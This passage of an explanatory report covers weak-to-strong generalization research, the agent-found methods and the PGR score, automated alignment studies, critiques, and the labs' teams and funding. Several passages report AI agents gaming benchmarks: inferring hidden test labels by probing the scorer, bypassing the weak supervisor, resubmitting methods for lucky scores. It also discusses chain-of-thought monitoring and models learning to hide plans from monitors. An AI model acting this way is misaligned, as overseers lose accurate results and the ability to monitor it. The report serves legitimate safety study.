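1. Show the strong model each pair of responses in both orders. At each layer, fit a simple classifier to the model's internal activations that gives consistent answers whichever response comes first, and keep the layer where this works best.
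2. The classifier separates the responses into two groups but can't tell which group is better. Choose the interpretation that agrees with most of the weak labels.
3. Resample the training data, favoring examples where the classifier and the weak label agree and at least one is confident. Where they disagree, make the example much less likely to appear.
4. Fine-tune the strong model on the weak labels for these examples, in one pass.
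5. Make small random changes to the model's adjustable weights and move toward the changes that make its answers more confident and more consistent when the responses swap places.
6. Repeat everything with 16 random starting points and average the predictions, leaving out the extremes.

Step 5 uses no labels. If *p* is the model's probability that the first response is better, and *p*′ is the same probability after the two responses change places, the score for a pair is roughly

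$$\big(1-|p-(1-p')|\big)\times|2p-1|$$

A model that gives response A a probability of 0.9 in both positions has *p* = 0.9 and *p*′ = 0.1, and scores 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. A model that gives 0.9 to whichever response comes first scores 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The score penalizes position bias but not a consistent preference based on the wrong criterion, a weakness ICM shares. A model that always chose the longer response with 90% confidence would also score 0.8, so the method still needs the earlier steps to direct it toward quality.

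The second method, with a PGR of 0.78, corrects the weak labels instead of only choosing among them:

1. Ask the untrained strong model which response is better, using several prompts and both orders.
2. Estimate how reliable the weak label is for each example. Useful clues include the weak model's confidence, how much the strong model's answer varies between prompts, and whether the two models agree.
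3. Combine the strong model's opinion and the weak label by Bayes's rule.
4. Train the strong model on the resulting probabilities, use its new predictions to revise the reliability estimates, and do this twice.

Suppose the strong model gives response A a probability of 0.8 and the weak label favors B. If the weak label is right 60% of the time on such examples, the corrected probability of A is

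$$\frac{0.8\times0.4}{0.8\times0.4+0.2\times0.6}\approx0.73$$

and the method overrules the weak label. If the label is right 90% of the time, the probability of A falls to about 0.31 and the label stands. The correction depends on the strong model having an opinion. Had it given A a probability of 0.5, the weak label would have stood in both cases.

Wen and colleagues present a third method, "overlap density," as an example of an "alien" idea that people might not have thought of. It keeps the half of the training data whose weak labels best fit the strong model's representation, for instance because similar examples have the same label. It reached 0.75. The idea has partial precedents. Shin, Cooper and Sala used the same term in 2024 for the share of examples containing both easy and hard patterns, and comparing neighboring examples recalls Hunter Lang and colleagues' explanation of how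 students correct their teachers.

The fourth and fifth methods are simpler. One trains the student on the more confident half of the weak labels, then on all of them at half the learning rate, and reached a PGR of 0.68. The other measures how much the student's error on each example falls during training and softens the labels of examples the student hardly learns. It reached 0.62.

A two-stage training schedule seems too small a change to triple the human score. The human baselines may have been poorly tuned, or the agents' repeated use of the scoring server may have inflated their results. Either explanation would make the 0.97 less meaningful.

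### Transfer to other tasks and to a commercial model

Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods from the chat task to mathematics and code, changing only their settings. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter about twice the best human result. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. That method relied on answers the strong model gave before training, which were much less accurate for code.

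These results are the best evidence that the agents did more than exploit quirks of the chat data, since doing so would probably not have helped with mathematics. The code result is less impressive, and all three tasks used the same pair of small models.

The production test used Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's own training systems, and a dataset of preferences about helpful chat responses. The best configuration improved accuracy by 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. Anthropic described this as a test of the agents' "most effective method," and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* also reported that the winning method had failed. But according to the technical account, the method tested was label correction, whose PGR of 0.78 was well below the best, so the agents' top method may never have been tested in production.

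Label correction failed because Sonnet 4's pretrained version had only faint preferences between the responses, which gave Bayes's rule little basis for overriding the weak labels. Wen and colleagues had asked the model only for an immediate choice between A and B. They suspect that letting it reason first would bring out stronger preferences, and they attribute the result to their own failure of elicitation. That is plausible, but it means a developer would have to solve one elicitation problem before using the method to solve another.

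### Raising the score without solving the problem

The agents also found ways to get a high PGR without learning from the weak supervisor. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor. In the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, or grouped them by which AI model had written them and learned which groups contained more errors. Some worked out hidden test labels by changing individual predictions and seeing how the score changed.

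None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. When one trick was blocked, the agents found others, and limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, such as ten over hundreds of hours. Anthropic says its researchers detected the cheating and disqualified the affected entries, and it recommends that people inspect the methods as well as the scores. Wen and colleagues warn that the harder test questions did not expose the tricks in mathematics and code, because those questions contained the same patterns. They propose testing each method on entirely new datasets.

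Repeated scoring is harder to police because it can happen without breaking any rules. An agent can train the same method from many random starting points and keep the best result. If chance varies PGR with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 100 otherwise identical runs will on average score about 0.125 too high. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that with unlimited submissions their test set is "essentially" a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods rather than to report a final score. This selection probably inflated the 0.97, but it could not plausibly explain a rise from 0.23.

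### Whether this counts as automating alignment research

In *Import AI 454* (2026), Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, called the study a very early sign that AI research could be automated. He noted that people had supplied the varied starting directions, and thought the important question was when AI systems could propose good directions themselves.

A month before the April study, the alignment researcher David Demitri Africa argued in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026) that running experiments was no longer the main obstacle. He thought it was harder to turn a vague concern into a precise question and decide whether the question captured the concern, and he did not expect AI to take over that work within 18 months. The study fits his argument well. Burns and colleagues had turned the worry about supervising stronger models into a metric, PGR, in 2023, and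 Anthropic's researchers had chosen the models and removed obvious shortcuts from the data before the agents started.

The most detailed criticism comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) treat the April study as an early stage of automation, in which people choose the measure and agents improve the score. They expect agents to eventually invent ideas like weak-to-strong generalization and measures like PGR. A flaw in such a measure would then affect all the research that relied on it.

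Their argument applies even if agents don't deliberately sabotage the work. Developers train agents to produce research that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Some may also differ from the mistakes humans make. In many sciences, later experiments would expose these errors, but with an advanced AI system, an error might come to light only after a developer had deployed a dangerous model.

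Bowkis and colleagues add that agents could produce correct papers and still reach a badly wrong conclusion by counting the same evidence several times. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is secretly pursuing its own goals, and ten papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. But if they all rest on one theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are therefore worthless, the probability is about 5%.

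This criticism applies directly to Anthropic's hope of using better weak-to-strong methods to train agents for fuzzy research tasks. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if nobody can judge performance on a task, nobody can measure whether training has carried over to it. A high PGR on chat, mathematics and code is some reason for optimism, but assuming that the training also works on fuzzy tasks still requires the same leap of faith that Leike described in 2023.

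Their proposed experiments nevertheless resemble the weak-to-strong design. One would use tasks that an expert can judge but a non-expert can't, and use the expert's answers to test how well the non-expert supervises. Bowkis and colleagues regard research on generalization as one of two leading ways to make automated alignment work. If they are right, automating alignment research makes the original question more important, and that question remains open despite the agents' success on PGR.

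### From weak supervision to other problems

In August, Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) presented a larger study as building on the April experiment. The study kept the automated researchers but dropped the weak supervisor. Chen and colleagues had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten known problems in small open models, including deception, flattery of users and the invention of unsupported claims.

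Like PGR, the new score measures the fraction of a gap that training closes, but here the gap on each test runs from the untrained model's score to a perfect score. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of this fraction across three to five tests, which is zero if the fraction is zero on even one test. For example, a method that closes 80% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third scores 0, while one that closes 50% on all three scores 0.5.

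Chen and colleagues made cheating harder than it had been in April. A monitoring model read each method's code before training could begin, and the agents had to write up the method before seeing its result. The agents never saw the test questions, and a further test was hidden from them entirely. A later review found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. The safeguards may have worked, but the review may also have missed some cheating.

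The leading methods improved scores on the hidden test for all ten problems. They also beat ideas from 28 researchers with AI safety experience on all seven problems for which the researchers had proposed any. The conditions were again unequal, since the researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' best method came from roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

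They also tested Clark's question about directions. Thirty runs that began from a human researcher's idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose for themselves, and giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either. In April, assigned directions had seemed to matter a lot. The results may differ because the April directions were vague hints meant to get the agents to try different approaches, while the August ones were specific proposals that the agents had to try first. People still chose the ten problems and the tests, so the August study is weaker evidence about Africa's concern than about Clark's.

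One of its experiments comes close to the Superalignment team's plan for each generation of AI to help align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 brought the model's score on an automated behavior audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. The training data had only about 2,400 examples.

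This attempt went much better than the April one on Sonnet 4, partly because the agent could work directly on the commercial model instead of carrying over a method from a small one. The agent also optimized the audit score that Chen and colleagues reported, and they did not test whether the improvement would last through extensive further training. The experiment did not test weak-to-strong generalization, even though a weaker model was improving a stronger one. The agent learned from the audit which training data worked, and the stronger model did not have to learn a task from the weaker model's mistaken answers.

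Outside researchers have used the April study's public code to study how agents cheat. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) included the weak-to-strong problem as one of 13 research tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2. In a set of 169 recorded runs from the 13 tasks, the typical run contained 264 commands, one of which involved cheating. The work was meant to help monitors find such commands, not to check or improve on the 0.97 result.

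On this evidence, the agents' work has advanced automated research more than weak-to-strong generalization. The August study moved to problems without a weak supervisor, and *Aligning Autoresearch* treats PGR as one score among many that an agent might try to game. The April methods could still revive the agenda, because they are public and the best of them did well on a task where OpenAI's methods had failed. The obvious next experiment is to run that best method on a much larger student, with labels from people instead of a half-billion-parameter model, and to keep the test answers from the agents until the end.

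## People, money and computing power behind the agenda by December 2026

By December 2026, researchers at universities and companies other than OpenAI had written more than two dozen papers on weak-to-strong generalization. OpenAI does not appear to have published a follow-up to its first paper on the subject. Most of the later experiments used public models far smaller than GPT-4, and the grants that supported some of the work could not pay for access to larger models.

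### OpenAI's safety teams after August 2024

None of the safety teams that OpenAI is known to have created or closed since 2024 had Superalignment's task. Sam Altman announced the Mission Alignment team in September 2024. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, its job was to promote the company's stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* misleadingly describes the team as Superalignment's successor. By February 2026 OpenAI had closed it and moved its seven employees elsewhere.

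Technical alignment work continued in OpenAI's other groups, including safety systems, which Johannes Heidecke took over in 2024. His work covered model alignment and tests for dangerous capabilities. He left in July 2026, and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. The Next Web reported that Chen told staff safety work should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about frontier models. OpenAI had given a similar reason for ending Superalignment.

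The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded Preparedness, the team that assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denied this in a statement added to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety. In both accounts, senior researchers handle separate risks, so the disagreement is mostly about whether they still form a team. Preparedness measured what models could do, so its closure, if it happened, would have had little direct effect on research into training models with poor labels.

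### OpenAI's bet on reading models' reasoning

OpenAI's published priorities are a better guide to the agenda than its organization chart. Jakub Pachocki, who replaced Ilya Sutskever as chief scientist, set them out in *An Alien Mind* in September 2026. Pachocki (2026) argued that checking whether alignment methods work is arguably even more important than the methods themselves, because people can't be sure how a model will behave in situations unlike its training. OpenAI's "primary bet" for this checking has been chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

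A monitor that reads a coding agent's reasoning can catch a plan to change the tests instead of fixing the program, even if the finished code looks fine. If developers punished the model for writing such plans, it might learn to leave them out of its reasoning and carry them out anyway. OpenAI therefore tries to train models on their results without supervising the reasoning.

Pachocki wrote that OpenAI was becoming less able to rely on this method. Models now mix reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers do have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their reasoning and can do more without writing it down. He hoped to improve the method and combine it with monitors that read a model's internal activations.

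Monitoring can show that training has gone wrong, but developers still need a way to train the model correctly. Pachocki described two main approaches. In the first, a grader, usually another AI system, scores the model's actions against written principles, and reinforcement learning rewards the actions that score well. He said this works well on average but can fail in situations that the training did not cover. In the second, developers use pretraining data or specially written datasets to encourage aligned behavior, but later training toward difficult goals can erode that behavior.

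The grader in the first approach can become a weak supervisor, because it rewards bad work whenever it misses the flaws. OpenAI therefore still faces the problem that Collin Burns's group studied, even if nobody there calls it weak-to-strong generalization. Pachocki called generalization the fundamental challenge of alignment. He also wrote that OpenAI had no satisfactory theory of it and was unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

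He wants some of that help to come from an automated AI researcher working with people on alignment. This brings back a central part of the 2023 Superalignment plan. Burns and colleagues had meant weak-to-strong methods to help make such a system trustworthy, whereas Pachocki's essay relies more on monitoring and on slowing development when confidence in safety is too low.

Two later OpenAI documents have a similar emphasis. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) combines aligning models with isolating them during research, blocking harmful actions and monitoring behavior. *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) covers fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits that try to provoke bad behavior. These methods measure how a trained model behaves, while performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how much a model learned from poor labels.

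Computing power seems to have gone to the same priorities. In 2026, Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and new monitoring systems. His remarks, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, don't include an amount, so they don't show whether OpenAI has kept its disputed 2023 computing pledge.

### Dropped, or continued without publication

OpenAI probably dropped weak-to-strong generalization as a separate program. Burns and both of the team's leaders had left by August 2024, and the company named a different method as its main approach. It kept publishing other alignment work, including informal updates on its *Alignment Research Blog*, such as a method for finding the conversations most worth checking for safety problems. Posting a modest weak-to-strong result there would take little effort, so two years of active work would probably have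 led to some published result.

Publications may not show all the work companies do on weak-to-strong generalization. A method that gets expert-level performance out of a model using cheap, unreliable labels would be commercially valuable, and a company might keep it secret for that reason alone. Publications can be an incomplete record of other research too. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) combined a review of papers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with an analysis of what each company has incentives to study.

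Pachocki wrote that GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in 2026, was the first to benefit from "some important advancements" in alignment that the company had long pursued. Some of these could involve learning from weak supervision, but OpenAI has not described them, so outside researchers can't test or build on them.

### Google DeepMind and Safe Superintelligence

Google DeepMind has focused more on improving supervision than on learning from bad supervision. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues at the company had weaker language models answer questions as judges, with help from stronger models. The judges were more accurate after a debate between two strong models than after hearing from a single strong model assigned at random to argue for the right or the wrong answer. They were also more accurate with debate than when answering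 alone if the debaters could read a passage hidden from the judges. On tasks without hidden information, such as mathematics, the results were mixed.

Kenton and colleagues did not train a strong model on the judges' verdicts, so they did not test whether it could learn to avoid the judges' mistakes. Google DeepMind's 2025 plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, also relies heavily on amplified oversight, the company's term for using AI to help people judge AI. A second line of defense, including monitoring and access limits, is meant to contain a model that is misaligned despite its training.

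Safe Superintelligence (SSI), the company Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, has far more money than any academic group. By late July 2026 it had raised more than $7 billion but released no notable models or research papers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). That month Nvidia invested in the company after a rare look at its secret research, in a deal that will increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. Sutskever said the company had research "worthy of scaling up." In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested that a product might be close.

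Sutskever now has the resources to repeat the 2023 experiments at a much larger scale. Nothing public shows that he has done so, or that weak-to-strong generalization is part of his company's plan. The company's stated goal of safe superintelligence would make the problem hard to avoid, but he may have a different solution in mind.

### The Fast Grants and later funding

Alongside the December 2023 paper, OpenAI announced *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million program for outside research on aligning superhuman AI, and listed weak-to-strong generalization first among the topics. Academic laboratories, nonprofits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million, according to the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened fast grants*. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and other research costs.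 Applications closed on February 18, 2024.

Some of the money came from Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. In For Our Posterity's *Superalignment Fast Grants* (2023), Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the paper's authors, thanked Schmidt for his support. A commenter on the forum post wrote that at least half of the money came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organization, but gave no source.

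The fund could have paid for 100 grants of the smallest size or five of the largest. The grants helped pay for theory papers by Wu and Sahai and by Hunter Lang and colleagues, and so kept some of the research going when OpenAI no longer had a team for it. They can't be credited with most of the later literature without a full list of recipients and their papers.

OpenAI does not appear to have run a second round of grants under the Fast Grants name. In February 2026 it committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund set up by the UK government's AI Security Institute, according to Gend's *OpenAI Funds Research*. The fund typically gives independent projects £50,000 to £1 million to reduce risks from misaligned AI. In April OpenAI also launched a Safety Fellowship for outside researchers. Both programs are broader than the Fast Grants. Weak-to-strong projects could qualify, but neither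 program guarantees them a share of the funding.

Anthropic has funded the work through its Fellows Program, which brings in outside researchers for a limited time. The April 2026 search for weak-to-strong methods was an Anthropic Fellows study, and Chen and colleagues did their August work on other alignment failures in the same program. The program gives newcomers a route into a leading company, but a long-term agenda is less secure when it relies on fellowships that end after one project than when it has a permanent team.

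Cost is no longer a serious obstacle to small experiments. The research half of one Fast Grants fellowship, $75,000, would have paid for the $18,000 April search about four times. But fine-tuning a company's best unreleased model requires the company's permission, however much the applicant can pay.

### Papers, citations and researchers

The 2023 paper by Burns and colleagues has been widely cited. In June 2025, the Chinese academic index AMiner listed 267 citations, about 15 for each month since the paper's release. Other indexes cover different publications and may give different totals, so measuring a trend requires checking the same index at several dates.

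In their May 2026 study of pretraining, Yao and colleagues cite at least 16 other papers with "weak-to-strong" or "weak to strong" in the title. Those papers range in subject from image models and trustworthiness to the theory of knowledge distillation, an older technique in which one model learns from another's output.

At least nine papers had the phrase in their titles in 2024, at least 13 in 2025 and at least seven in 2026. The sample is incomplete, and some papers are dated by conference publication and others by first release. Interest outlasted the Superalignment team by more than two years, but these counts are not enough to tell whether it has started to fall.

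The subject has also become an ordinary part of academic machine learning, with papers accepted at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR. NeurIPS accepted the theory of Charikar and colleagues in 2024 and the distribution-shift study of Jeon and colleagues in 2025, and ICLR accepted the deception tests of Yang and colleagues. Newer papers extend the design beyond yes-or-no questions. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (ICLR 2026), Ruimeng Ye and colleagues applied it to agents that take many actions in a row. They arranged a weak model's recorded attempts, including its failures, into branching trees and searched them to train a stronger agent.

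Far fewer people seem to work on the problem full time. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the field, estimates 2 to 20 full-time equivalents, a total that includes part-time work. The estimate is rough. The previous edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), warned that its compilers spent only about an hour on each entry, and the 2025 entry lists four of the 13 or more papers that appeared that year.

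The estimate and the paper counts can both be roughly right. Thirty people who each spend a tenth of their time on the subject add up to three full-time researchers, and they could write a good number of papers. But they would find it harder to carry out a four-year plan than a team of 25 whose main job was that plan.

The four papers in the 2025 survey also show that the work has moved away from OpenAI. The 2023 paper had twelve authors, all at OpenAI. The four later papers had lead authors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a research institute in Tübingen, Alibaba and Renmin University of China. Four papers are too few to estimate how much of the work each country or type of institution does, and one of them, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, is mainly about the neighboring approach, scalable oversight.

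A larger weakness of citation counts as a measure of progress on alignment is that a paper can cite Burns and colleagues as a reason to care about superhuman AI, then study a practical problem with today's models. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), for example, trains models on long reasoning written by much weaker ones and presents this as a cheaper way to improve reasoning. This is a legitimate use of the idea and may help alignment, but it adds as much to the citation count as an experiment with human supervisors and a frontier model would. Citation counts also don't show whether results replicate, so ten papers that improve PGR on the same science questions look like ten advances even if none of the methods would work on another dataset.

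### The size of the experiments

The table compares the largest student models in some of the main experiments since 2023. Model sizes are in billions of parameters (B).

| Year | Study | Institution | Weak supervisor | Largest student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Burns and colleagues | OpenAI | Smaller models from the GPT-4 family | GPT-4 |
| 2024 | EleutherAI | EleutherAI | Qwen1.5, 0.5B | Llama 3, 8B |
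| 2025 | Lang and colleagues, on debate | Alibaba | Qwen, 7B | Qwen, 14B |
| 2025 | Goel and colleagues | Institutes in Tübingen and elsewhere | Several models, 1–3B | Several models, 7–9B |
| 2025 | Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt | University of California, Berkeley | A smaller model | A 70B model |
| 2026 | Wen and colleagues, main search | Anthropic | Qwen1.5, 0.5B | Qwen3, 4B |
| 2026 | Wen and colleagues, production test | Anthropic | A weaker model | Claude Sonnet 4 |

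Academic papers, though numerous, have not replaced experiments on frontier models. Of the studies in the table, only OpenAI's original study and Anthropic's production test used a leading company's commercial model as the student. The gain in Anthropic's test was too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic also used Claude 4 Sonnet in its 2025 work on unsupervised elicitation, but that method has no weak supervisor.

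The decline is somewhat smaller than parameter counts suggest, because developers have learned to get much more out of small models since 2023. A 70-billion-parameter student is also large enough to be useful. Researchers also have good reason to prefer small models, because they can run an experiment dozens of times, which matters when they are looking for an effect of a point or two of accuracy.

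The more serious loss is the wide gap between supervisor and student. By EleutherAI's rule of thumb, the student used about four times as much pretraining compute as the supervisor for Lang and colleagues and roughly five to 80 times as much for Goel and colleagues, compared with about ten million times as much at OpenAI's widest gap. When OpenAI used a GPT-2-level model to supervise GPT-4 and added the confidence loss, GPT-4 typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the language tasks. The capability gap is much smaller when the student is only a few times larger than its supervisor.

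Only experiments over such a wide range of models could have shown that, as the performance gap widens, students recover a smaller share of it in chess but a larger share on language tasks. To find out which pattern holds for a new task, researchers need a series of models from very weak to very strong, preferably with the same architecture and pretraining data. Public families such as Pythia and OLMo provide part of this range, but their strongest models are much weaker than the best commercial ones.

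OpenAI never released the models used in the first experiments, but the researchers who ran those experiments have moved to different organizations. OpenAI dismissed one of them, Pavel Izmailov, in 2024. His website lists contributions to OpenAI's o1 and to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4, and by autumn 2025 he was teaching machine learning at New York University.
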